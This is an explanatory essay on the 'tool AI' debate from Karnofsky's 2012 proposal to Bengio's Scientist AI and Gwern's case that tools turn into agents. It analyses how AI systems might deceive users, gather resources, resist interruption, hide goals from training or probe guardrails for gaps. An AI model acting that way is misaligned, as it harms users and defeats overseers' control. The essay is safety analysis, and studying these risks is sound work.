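# Tool AI: from Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal to the case for building tools instead of AGI

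## What did Karnofsky propose in 2012, and how did Yudkowsky reply?

Tool AI is the idea that powerful artificial intelligence should inform and assist the people who decide and act, rather than pursue goals in the world itself. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Software that displays a driving route is a tool, while a self-driving car is an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, proposed the idea in May 2012 as an objection to the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and best-known researcher, replied in June.

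The phrase "tool AI" has since changed meaning. Karnofsky used it for a way of running a program in which it works out its best answer, displays it and stops. The physicist Max Tegmark, who adopted the phrase years later, defines tool AI as AI that people can control. A system could meet one definition but not the other, so an objection to Karnofsky's version may not apply to Tegmark's.

A few other terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though Karnofsky in 2012 meant a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. A utility function gives every outcome a score, which an agent then tries to maximize. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it toward those that earn reward. A large language model is a neural network that developers train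 to predict text, and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Today's language models did not exist in 2012, and both sides mostly pictured an AGI as a program whose parts a programmer could name and rearrange.

### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In a short blog post, GiveWell (2010) expressed doubt that the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky gave his full reasons two years later in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where many of the Institute's supporters gathered. He has since changed his mind about parts of what follows, and he was working at the AI company Anthropic by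 the time of the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

In Karnofsky's summary, the Singularity Institute argued that someone might build an AGI in the next 20 to 100 years. The AGI would probably have a utility function, and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to maximise that function even if people objected. Most possible utility functions would be disastrous for us, so researchers had to learn to write a "Friendly" one, reasonably in line with what people want, before anyone switched such a machine on.

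Karnofsky's first objection was that this plan would probably fail even if the Institute did everything right. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof of Friendliness, because complicated plans usually go wrong when nobody can test and correct them along the way. In his second objection, he proposed an alternative, using Google Maps as his example. It considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and the software has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

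Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions, both of which start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the next-best actions, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky called the first version "tool mode". If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which second step to write.

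He had already sketched the program in an email of 18 May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later published as part of a longer exchange. Lightly reworded, it runs:

```
scoring_rule = build_from(user_request)
best_score = 0
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = scoring_rule(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
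report(best_action)
```

For example, a user might want to reach the airport quickly and dislike paying tolls. The scoring rule could start at 100 and subtract one point for every minute of travel and two points for every dollar of toll.

| Route | Predicted time | Toll | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 minutes | $6 | 58 |
| Ring road | 38 minutes | none | 62 |
| Town centre | 45 minutes | none | 55 |

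The loop checks the motorway first. Its score of 58 is higher than the starting value of 0, so it becomes the best route so far. The ring road scores 62 and replaces it. The town centre scores 55, which changes nothing. Up to this point, a tool and an agent run identical code. The tool then reaches `report` and displays the ring road along with the other two routes. If the user knows that the ring road closed this morning, which isn't in the data, they can rule it out and take the motorway. An agent has `execute` on the last line instead, so it sends the car towards the closure before the user can rule out the route.

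*Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post that restates the distinction, gives an example with higher stakes. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might come up with two plans, one to cure all diseases and one to kill everybody. It matters a great deal whether a person reads the plans before anything happens.

Karnofsky wrote that a tool has no driving utility function of any kind. The sketch does contain a utility function, but his point was that it only ranks the entries on a list. It does not determine what the program does next, because the last line is `report` whatever the scores are. Much of the later argument is about whether that stays true when the program reports something more complicated than a road.

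This is also how he distinguished a tool from an oracle, the Institute's usual term for an AI that only answers questions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an unfriendly agent with its own goals, and its keepers hoped to hold it in a box by force while they questioned it. In another version, the oracle has a carefully designed wish to be helpful, which he thought would be about as hard to design as Friendliness. A tool in his sense has no motivations, so it needs no box. It might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

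Karnofsky had two reasons for thinking tool mode should be the default picture of AGI. First, practically all existing software can run this way and usually does. IBM's Watson, for instance, answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores. Second, he had an intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring actions before taking any of them. If so, a programmer can leave out the instructions for taking them.

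Karnofsky did not rule out ever building an agent. He suggested that people could first use a tool-AGI to think through Friendliness and to examine what a proposed utility function would lead to before giving that function to an agent. He also called tools dangerous, though much less so than agents.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

The idea came out of a phone call on 10 May 2011 and six weeks of emails between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute's work. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was also on the call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" would turn out to be useful categories. Karnofsky argued that if you can build a computer that calculates how the world would respond to different actions, you can have it report the result. He was happy to call this a kind of oracle at that stage, and did not distinguish tools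 from oracles until a year later.

Tallinn's most important reply came within three days. He argued that even if a powerful predictor only answers questions, someone can connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere, and then sends them. The loop needs no intelligence of its own, because the predictor supplies all of it. Together they make a powerful optimiser, which could also query the predictor for improvements to its own code and install them.

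Karnofsky largely accepted this. Asked whether adding such a loop would be trivial, he answered "Probably though not definitely". But he thought it was the wrong thing to worry about. Google Maps does not drive your car unless you go to the trouble of connecting it, and he thought no reasonable person would be tempted to connect an AGI that way. He worried more about a human user who wanted power and would ask the machine for superweapons. He wrote that the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a machine "probably wins".

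Tool mode removes the danger that the machine has aims of its own, but it does not make the machine's answers harmless. Karnofsky conceded in his 2012 post that the owner can change the machine out of tool mode. He concluded that the Singularity Institute's research on Friendliness would not stop a malicious owner either.

Tallinn also objected to the prediction function, which Karnofsky described as a human-quality method for turning data into predictions, running on better hardware. Tallinn replied that once the system counts as an AGI, the function becomes "a rug" under which every unsolved problem is swept. Predicting the world well might require the system to gather resources or run experiments, and nothing in the sketch showed that it would have no side effects. Karnofsky answered that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that computers evaluate complicated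 formulas all the time without interfering in the world.

Karnofsky and Tallinn never settled their disagreement. By the end, Tallinn saw a less than 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AGI would be a tool that had no side effects and that nobody would use to build another kind of AGI. He attributed a figure of 99% or more to Karnofsky, who said this was not exactly his position but might be close enough for the time being. Karnofsky thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the whole discussion obsolete first.

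### Three replies he expected

One of the three counterarguments Karnofsky took up in the 2012 post was that AGI will come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and that such a process must produce an agent. He doubted both claims. He wrote that self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" so far, and that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or stop at a set level of intelligence, and come out as a better tool. He added that software able to improve itself in the relevant way would probably already be good enough to use as a strong tool-AGI. In the thread under Paul Crowley's repost, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter described a tool that would display a proposed rewrite of its own code, which would take effect only when a person installed it.

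He also considered the worry that scoring options well requires more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. His tool takes its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few simple operations known to be safe, such as Google queries. If more data would help, it displays a recommendation to collect some, with reasons. As people gain experience, they can drop particular steps of human review. This is sensible engineering, but it can gradually turn a tool into an agent even when there is a good reason for each change.

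The third counterargument was that people will build agents anyway to beat their rivals to power. Karnofsky replied that anyone who does this is already ignoring the conventional wisdom about what is safe, and would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. His remedy was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the Institute fairly well, but it doesn't refute the prediction that people will build agents, and it assumes that anyone who builds one is reckless and wants power. Another commenter on the repost gave more ordinary motives, noting that driverless cars, autopilots and trading algorithms act on their own because they are faster or better than a person at the controls.

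### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, restated the proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and made four points about it, two of which are more a defence of the Institute than a criticism of the idea. He argued that building a safe tool would take nearly the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and someone has to work out how to pick out "the user" inside that model. The relevant skill is reading a formal specification and seeing what the machine would do. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. A trained reader can see from the equations that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal. He compared thinking that such a reader is useful only for agents to thinking that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not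 do it for a banana company. He granted that one part of the work would be unnecessary if the machine never modified itself.

Yudkowsky also argued that full-time safety specialists should judge designs like Karnofsky's, because someone has to compare the risks of self-modification with the risks of doing without it, and work out what is gained by having a plan pass through a human. He admitted that he had not made much progress on saying precisely what is gained, which is the central question in deciding whether tool mode is safer.

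Yudkowsky mainly attacked Karnofsky's sketch of how a tool AI would work. He argued that a programmer would have to turn the safe-sounding instruction "just make suggestions" into something much more exact. He identified four components that nobody knew how to build: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world, one that finds good plans without checking every possible action, and one that explains the chosen plan.

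Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not examine every route when it looks for a plan. For hard problems, the answer depends on the quirks of the search as well as on the scoring rule. Anyone can count the moves in a given Rubik's Cube solution, but finding a short solution can be hard. After researchers proved that some position needs at least 20 moves, they took another 15 years to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. To do so, they invented new methods and ran them on a computer cluster. He argued that a machine that outdoes humanity at this kind of search would have to do original research and write its own code, which is more than running a human predictive algorithm on faster hardware.

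Users may be unable to check a program's explanation of its recommendation. The true explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a planning machine recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, nobody may be able to check that the resulting protein folds as predicted. The user in the airport example could overrule the program because they knew something about roads, but here the user has to take the answer on trust. The obvious remedy is to add understanding to the scoring rule, so that the program prefers reports that leave the user with accurate beliefs.

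In the thread *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, the LessWrong commenter Viliam_Bur gave an example of how this can fail, which Yudkowsky used in simplified form. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Suppose a drug would work and costs $2,000. The program goes through possible reports, predicts how the patient will react to each, and scores it on whether it proves accurate and how little the patient ends up spending. "Take the drug" is accurate and costs $2,000. "You will die soon, whatever you do" costs nothing. It would be false if nobody heard it, but the program predicts that the patient will despair and commit suicide, which would make the report true and also get rid of the disease. The program therefore gives this report the higher score.

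The airport program scored routes, but this one scores sentences by their effects, so it optimises its reports as it would any other action, without malice. Other scoring rules cause different problems. If the program scores only how good the final outcome is, it may choose a falsehood that leads the patient to a good outcome. If it scores how happy the patient is, Yudkowsky noted, it will favour persuading the patient to take drugs.

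A commenter in the same thread objected that a well-built tool would optimise the answer and then present it by a separate method that takes no account of the effect on the listener. This is a good objection, and it matches Karnofsky's sketch, in which the score never determines how the answer is reported. So the example refutes only the most natural repair to his design once the answers become too complicated for people to follow, not the design itself. Yudkowsky's comment in the thread was more moderate than his essay. He did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents, only to deny that calling something a tool makes the mathematics much easier to get right.

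Yudkowsky also argued that the Institute had not been negligent. Karnofsky had complained that it published practically nothing on why an AGI would have to be an agent. Yudkowsky replied that tool AI had not been the obvious solution for John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, I. J. Good or Isaac Asimov either, and that the leading AI textbook gave 3.5 pages to AI risk without mentioning it. Everyone has a favourite solution, he argued, and nobody can answer them all in advance. He also disputed the claim that software is naturally advisory, arguing that most software doesn't communicate with us and that we notice the software that does. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

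The counterexamples seriously weaken the claim that software usually runs as a tool, but are less damaging to the claim that it can. Karnofsky has the stronger argument on negligence, since the Institute's whole case assumed that an AGI would pursue goals, and a critic may fairly ask for the argument behind a central premise. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, had more or less conceded this before the post appeared. He told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct or wrong in ways the Institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing", and he put the part on tools in the second group.

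### The comments

Muehlhauser published his own reply in July. He mostly repeated Yudkowsky's points about tools but put more weight on incentives, arguing that even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that building tools would be enough. He also argued that the first objection, about the danger of even a Friendly AGI, depended on the second, because it mattered only if something safer was available. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that even if tools turned out to be no safer, there might be other approaches that the Institute had not thought of.

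In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky tried to be more precise, using AIXI as a test case. If someone had an efficient approximation of AIXI, the program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, using fixed procedures not driven by a utility function. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then implement the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds.

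Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not be used this way. It predicts its own sensory input by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what those programs represent, so a user could not give it a goal about the outside world or get a readable plan from it. Another commenter thought this too pessimistic, since people could sample the futures AIXI predicts and inspect the programs behind them. Yudkowsky also doubted that fixed procedures could describe a plan's effects, because every plan has countless effects and the user cares about only some of them. For example, a plan to rescue his grandmother from a burning house might destroy her music collection, and a program without the information that music matters might leave this out of its description.

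Karnofsky answered that ordinary software routinely overcomes such obstacles. Google Maps, for example, works from limited inputs and does not think as he does, yet it shows him a map he can use. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks a favourite set of comparisons and predicts that AI will turn out like the rest of the set. A third participant pointed out that Google Maps is easy to understand because human designers worked out in advance how to display a route. An AGI that solves problems in any field would have to work out for itself how to explain each kind of answer. Someone would then have to define what makes an explanation useful, which is the same problem as in the example of the patient and the drug.

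Karnofsky had no reply to that, and said he and Yudkowsky were left with different intuitions about how feasible, safe and useful the tool approach would be. He asked the Institute for detailed examples of existing algorithms where testing through an interface had failed and something closer to advance proof had been necessary. A commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Those are good examples of software that people must get right before using it, but we can't learn much from either about whether a person reading an AGI's proposals would catch the bad ones.

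## Can a powerful AI answer questions without pursuing goals of its own?

Karnofsky described a tool with no motivations, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could specify such a program for problems much harder than planning a drive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the disagreement in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that a program good enough at finding answers might start to behave like an agent even if nobody had designed it to.

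### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems into four types. Suppose a town wants to stop its river from flooding and gives the problem to a system of each type.

| Type | Bostrom's definition | What it does for the town |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Replies that a spillway upstream would work |
| Genie | Carries out one high-level command, then waits for the next | Builds the spillway, then waits |
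| Sovereign | Acts on its own toward long-range objectives | Runs the flood defences for decades, buying land and changing the plan as it sees fit |
| Tool | Not designed for goal-directed behaviour | Runs the flood calculations and displays the results |

An oracle and a tool can look alike because the two categories overlap. Bostrom allowed that an oracle could be either a tool without goals or an agent that can act only by giving answers. Such an agent might choose an answer for its effect on what the people who read it do next.

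Bostrom also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. If the town only asks its genie questions, it has an oracle. If it asks the oracle every morning what to do next and always follows the advice, the result is close to a sovereign, only slower. A genie with the command "protect this town forever" is hard to tell from a sovereign. So the types differ mainly in how people try to keep control of them, and little in what they could eventually bring about.

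An oracle may not be the safest of the three, or a sovereign the most dangerous. Bostrom agreed that an oracle is easier to confine than a genie. If people had to lock a genie away from the world, they might as well use it as an oracle and ask it for blueprints. He also thought an oracle with the wrong goals could be useful when its answers are easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. But an oracle gives great power to whoever asks the questions, while a sovereign with well-chosen goals would not depend on one person's judgement. And an oracle or genie that is an agent underneath is still a powerful agent whose goals differ from ours, even if those goals look harmless.

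A genie could describe what it is about to do and wait for approval, but this may improve safety less than it seems to. The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 15* (2014) that the genie has to summarise, because the future is too big to describe in full. If the genie already knew that people would hate some detail, it would have chosen another plan. If it has no idea that the detail matters, it will probably leave it out. The preview helps only when the genie has noticed the detail and is unsure how people will feel about it. A tool that summarises its results has the same problem.

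Grace suggested that Bostrom's types differ in two ways that can vary independently: how far a system acts on preferences, and how much say people have while it runs. For example, she imagined a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books, with nobody supervising it and no outcome it is trying to reach.

### Bostrom's argument against tools

Bostrom starts with ordinary software, which is fairly safe because a programmer has worked out what it should do. As AI improves, programmers can hand over more of that work. In the extreme case, they write only a test for success and let the machine search for anything that passes. Weak searches of this kind are common and harmless. Bostrom thought the danger begins when the search becomes powerful and general, and that it could then go wrong in two ways.

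The search may find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended. Bostrom described an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. The winning circuit was instead a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. In the town's case, a search for a plan that leaves no home flooded for 50 years could return a plan to demolish the homes. People would notice that flaw, but they might miss a similar one in a plan too complicated to follow. If the town carries out a flawed plan that an oracle reported, the harm is the same as if a genie had carried it out.

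The search process itself may also be dangerous. A powerful search program has to plan its own work, including where to look first, what data to collect and how to spend its computing time. The plan most likely to produce an answer might begin with acquiring more computers and stopping people from interrupting. A capable enough planner could work out that these steps would help, even if nobody gave it a goal of gaining resources or staying switched on. Bostrom concluded that it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people can inspect them, than to let one arise by accident.

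Bostrom's worry that a search might acquire more computing power applies only if something carries out the search's plans. Karnofsky's loop scores the routes on a list and cannot acquire a computer, whatever it calculates. A search with fixed memory and time can only reorder its own calculations. The worry does apply to a system that manages its own resources, and people often want powerful systems to do that.

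Yudkowsky had earlier made the stronger claim, reproduced in *Superintelligence 15*, that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". He reasoned that good answers to hard questions are very rare among all possible outputs, so a machine that finds them must be directing its own thinking towards them. He thought people overlook this because they don't notice wanting anything when someone asks them the time.

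Grace replied that hitting a narrow target isn't enough to make a system dangerous. For example, a tool could take a plan as input and describe its main consequences. An accurate description is a narrow target, but the tool selects it for its accuracy and not for its effect on the world. The tool may even compute the description directly from the plan, without searching through many candidates for the best one, much as a CT scanner can compute a picture of the body from X-ray measurements by a fixed formula.

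Grace also distinguished searching for plans from searching for things to say, much as a commenter had in the debate over Yudkowsky's example of the patient and the drug. If the program scores only the plans, a plan that sounds appalling keeps its score, and the program gains no score by making it sound appealing. Grace conceded that the reader might still miss what is wrong with the plan.

I think these replies defeat the claim that question-answering requires goals about the world. They are weaker against the worry that goals arise by accident, because they depend on our knowing what the program selects for. Developers don't write a neural network's procedure by hand. Training searches through possible networks, adjusting towards those that score well. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that such a search could produce a network that is itself an optimiser, with a goal different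 from the training objective. A network that gave accurate descriptions throughout training might have done so in pursuit of some other goal.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has tried to design an AI that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. His 2025 paper with Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate probabilities.

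"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" defines agency by three properties, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match the data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one category twice the weight. The paper argues that a system needs all three properties to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but not goal-directed, and its only action would be to state a probability.

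By this definition, a language model trained only on human text isn't goal-directed either. Further training usually makes it goal-directed, and even without that training, a prompt can make it write as a person with goals would. The proposal is therefore to train the full Scientist AI from scratch.

It has two parts. The world model proposes theories of cause and effect and gives each a weight, which depends on how well the theory fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival begins with 1/1,024 of the weight. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true. To do this it averages over the theories. The authors state the rule in words, and in symbols it is:

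```
P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, θ) × P(θ | D)
```

Here X is the question, Y the answer, D the data and θ a single theory, and the sum runs over all the theories.

Suppose the town wants to raise its levee and asks whether the higher levee will collapse within ten years. One theory, with a weight of 0.7, is that the levee stands on solid clay, which makes the chance of collapse 0.01. The other, with a weight of 0.3, is that a layer of sand runs underneath, which makes the chance 0.4.

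```
0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.007 + 0.12 = 0.127
```

The answer is 12.7%. A program that kept only the likelier theory would have given 1%, because nearly all of the danger comes from the other theory. Bengio and colleagues consider keeping both theories a major safety advantage, since ordinary training often settles on one explanation when several fit the data equally well.

The same example covers two of the three proposed uses. In scientific research, the system would look for the experiment that best separates the competing theories, in this case drilling a borehole, and people would carry it out. If the result were ten times as likely under the sand theory as under the other, the sand theory's weight would rise to about 0.81, the other's would fall to about 0.19, and the estimated risk of collapse would rise from 12.7% to about 33%. As a guardrail, the system would check the actions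 of other AIs. If an AI agent proposed to raise the levee and the town tolerated a 5% risk, the guardrail would block the plan even at the original 12.7%. It would also consider different readings of a safety rule, so that an agent couldn't get a plan approved by relying on one convenient interpretation. The third use is to help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and how.

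All of this requires the system to distinguish what is true from what people say. A language model learns that somebody might write "the levee is sound". Scientist AI would record that an engineer wrote it on a certain date, and treat whether the levee is sound as an unknown that might explain why the engineer wrote it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this conversion "contextualization" and lists what it must achieve, but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. Yudkowsky had asked for a formal specification, and Scientist AI is a partial one, because it defines quite exactly which number the machine should output but much less exactly how to compute it.

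### Can a neural network get close enough?

Nobody can compute the sum over all theories, because there are too many. Even in everyday cases, it is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains, but harder to estimate how likely it is that it rained if the grass is wet, because you have to consider sprinklers, snow and every other cause. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the result. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular domains, and had not yet shown that the methods scale.

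They compare training to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter, where each peak is a good theory. You can guess where other peaks might be, but you can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. If the network never finds the sand theory, it will give a risk of 1%, with no sign that anything is missing. They would give it every theory that human scientists have already proposed, which helps with known dangers. They also argue that more computing power brings the answers closer to the correct ones, whereas larger language models have shown more deceptive behaviour. If this holds, it is a real advantage, but it describes what happens as computing power grows without limit, and no one can say how much is enough.

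The 2026 paper is an attempt to show that the remaining errors would seldom be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues consider disasters that would require many wrong answers that fit together, such as understating the same danger across a long series of related questions. Accidental errors rarely line up like that. Training shouldn't line them up either, because it uses a fixed set of data and nothing that happens after people receive an answer feeds back into it. The authors call this consequence-invariance. They then prove a bound:

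```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group when untrained, randomly initialised networks are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

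The bound follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the main question is whether R and C are small. The paper argues that they are, because dangerous patterns are a tiny fraction of the possible ones and training provides no signal that points to them. This is a plausible argument rather than a measurement, and R would be very hard to measure because random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about what share of the accurate ones is dangerous. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as the missed sand theory.

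Consequence-invariance may be hard to maintain in practice too. Companies normally improve a product by choosing between versions based on how well each does after release, and the rule forbids developers from doing this with the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues discuss objections based on other researchers' earlier work, which wasn't about Scientist AI. One is Hubinger's worry about a hidden optimiser. They answer that such an optimiser, whatever its origin, would still have to produce the coordinated errors that the bound covers. Another comes from Paul Christiano and colleagues, who asked in 2021 how to get a model to report what it has actually learned when training can check only its answers. Scientist AI would have to build its explanations from plain statements and give each one a probability, and training would penalise statements that don't support the conclusion. LawZero, the organisation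 Bengio founded to build the system, describes a neutral estimator that checks a more creative generator. Bengio and colleagues admit that this doesn't fully solve Christiano's problem, because a network might encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An accurate predictor can influence events even if it has no goal of doing so. Suppose it forecasts a 5% chance of a bank run. Depositors stay calm, and the forecast turns out to be about right. If it had forecast 90%, they would have rushed to withdraw their money, and that forecast would have been right too. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied such predictions in 2020. Since both forecasts would be accurate, something other than accuracy has to determine which one the machine gives, and that could be a hidden preference.

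In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking an AI system to predict what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it before anyone read it. This prevents the system from choosing an answer for its effects, but the forecast may be wrong once somebody reads it. Another copy of the system would judge whether releasing the answer could cause harm.

The 2026 design lets the predictor account for the effect of its own answer. When several forecasts would each prove correct, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. I find this more convincing, though this supports part of Bostrom's argument, because the complete system selects some outputs for their effects on the world. Unlike an accidental agent, it does so by a rule that people wrote and can read, which is close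 to Bostrom's suggestion to build agents on purpose.

### Does a user who acts on the answers restore an agent?

A user can turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it inside a loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out each reply, like the one Jaan Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and state that their guarantees cover only the predictor's own potential misalignment, not deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of it.

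Their technical remedy is to have another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for harm. This requires a definition of harm, and they concede that one able to withstand strong optimisation would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They say theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it, so the predictor is never trained to get around it. But an agent that the guardrail checks may well look for gaps. In 2025 they said that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, and that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

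So a question-answering system without goals seems possible in principle, and it would remove the danger that the machine deceives people for its own ends. People could still turn it into an agent, but there is an easier way to get one, because companies already train language models to act as agents.

### What LawZero has built

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists. By September 2026 it had also received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

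LawZero has so far produced more theory than software. The July 2026 paper gives a design and proofs. It also suggests an experiment that could test the idea sooner, by training an existing language model further with the Scientist AI objective and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of other models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be the guardrail, which would monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

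The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* likewise described the immediate goal as a guardrail that attaches to existing commercial models. The 2025 plan was to make an early version by adapting a language model. This is quicker than training from scratch, but the adapted model would still tend to imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid. LawZero would also have to keep its guardrail as capable as the models it monitors, while much richer companies release new models every few months.

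## Has AI developed as tools or as agents?

Even if a powerful AI can work as a tool, companies may prefer to build agents. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen predicted that they would in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later revised). He argued that an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and that a system that can act also learns better.

### The cost of waiting for a person

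Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. It gives the gain in speed when only part of a process gets faster:

```
gain in speed = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)
```

Here h is the share of the original time taken by the part that doesn't get faster, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Gwern applied the formula to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, h is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

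Suppose a program takes one second to choose a trade and a person takes one second to approve it.

| Program's time | Total with the person | Gain with the person | Gain without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 seconds | none | 2 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.8 times | 20 times |
| 0.01 seconds | 1.01 seconds | 1.98 times | 200 times |

If a person and a program each account for half the time a task takes, removing the person doubles the speed. Once the program is a hundred times faster, the task gets done about 100 times faster without the person than with them. So the faster the program gets, the more speed a firm gives up by keeping someone in charge of it.

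People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human errors, including clicking on the wrong square.

The argument is strongest for quick, repeated decisions. But if an AI works on a bridge design for ten hours and an engineer reviews it in ten minutes, the review takes less than 2% of the total time, so skipping it would save little. Ten minutes may not be enough to find a subtle flaw, though. Gwern also accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but he thought "the pressure will always be there".

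### Do agents learn better?

Gwern considered his second argument more important. A system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments can learn more from the same effort.

Suppose an engineer knows only that a seal fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and wants to find the temperature to within a degree. A program that receives results from randomly chosen temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests. A program that chooses the temperatures itself needs ten, because it can start at 500, move to 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range.

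Gwern's main example from AI was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, then played against itself. Self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it reached positions that never occurred in the human games. Gwern added that a network trained only on human games can respond badly to very poor strategies, because people avoid them and the games contain hardly any examples.

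Many of the choices that Gwern counted as actions happen inside the calculation, such as which part of an image to process or which examples to train on next. He saw no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that a system might control. Which layers it controls matters a great deal for safety, though. A program can choose its next training photo and still only display its answer. AlphaGo played its practice games in simulation, and the finished program could recommend moves to a person. These examples are much stronger evidence for training by trial and error than for letting the trained system act in the world. In the seal example, the program could prompt the engineer to run each of the ten tests, though this would involve some waiting.

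Gwern also offered a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer, which makes it a tool. Everything a tool can do is therefore also open to an agent:

```
best result for an agent ≥ best result for a tool
```

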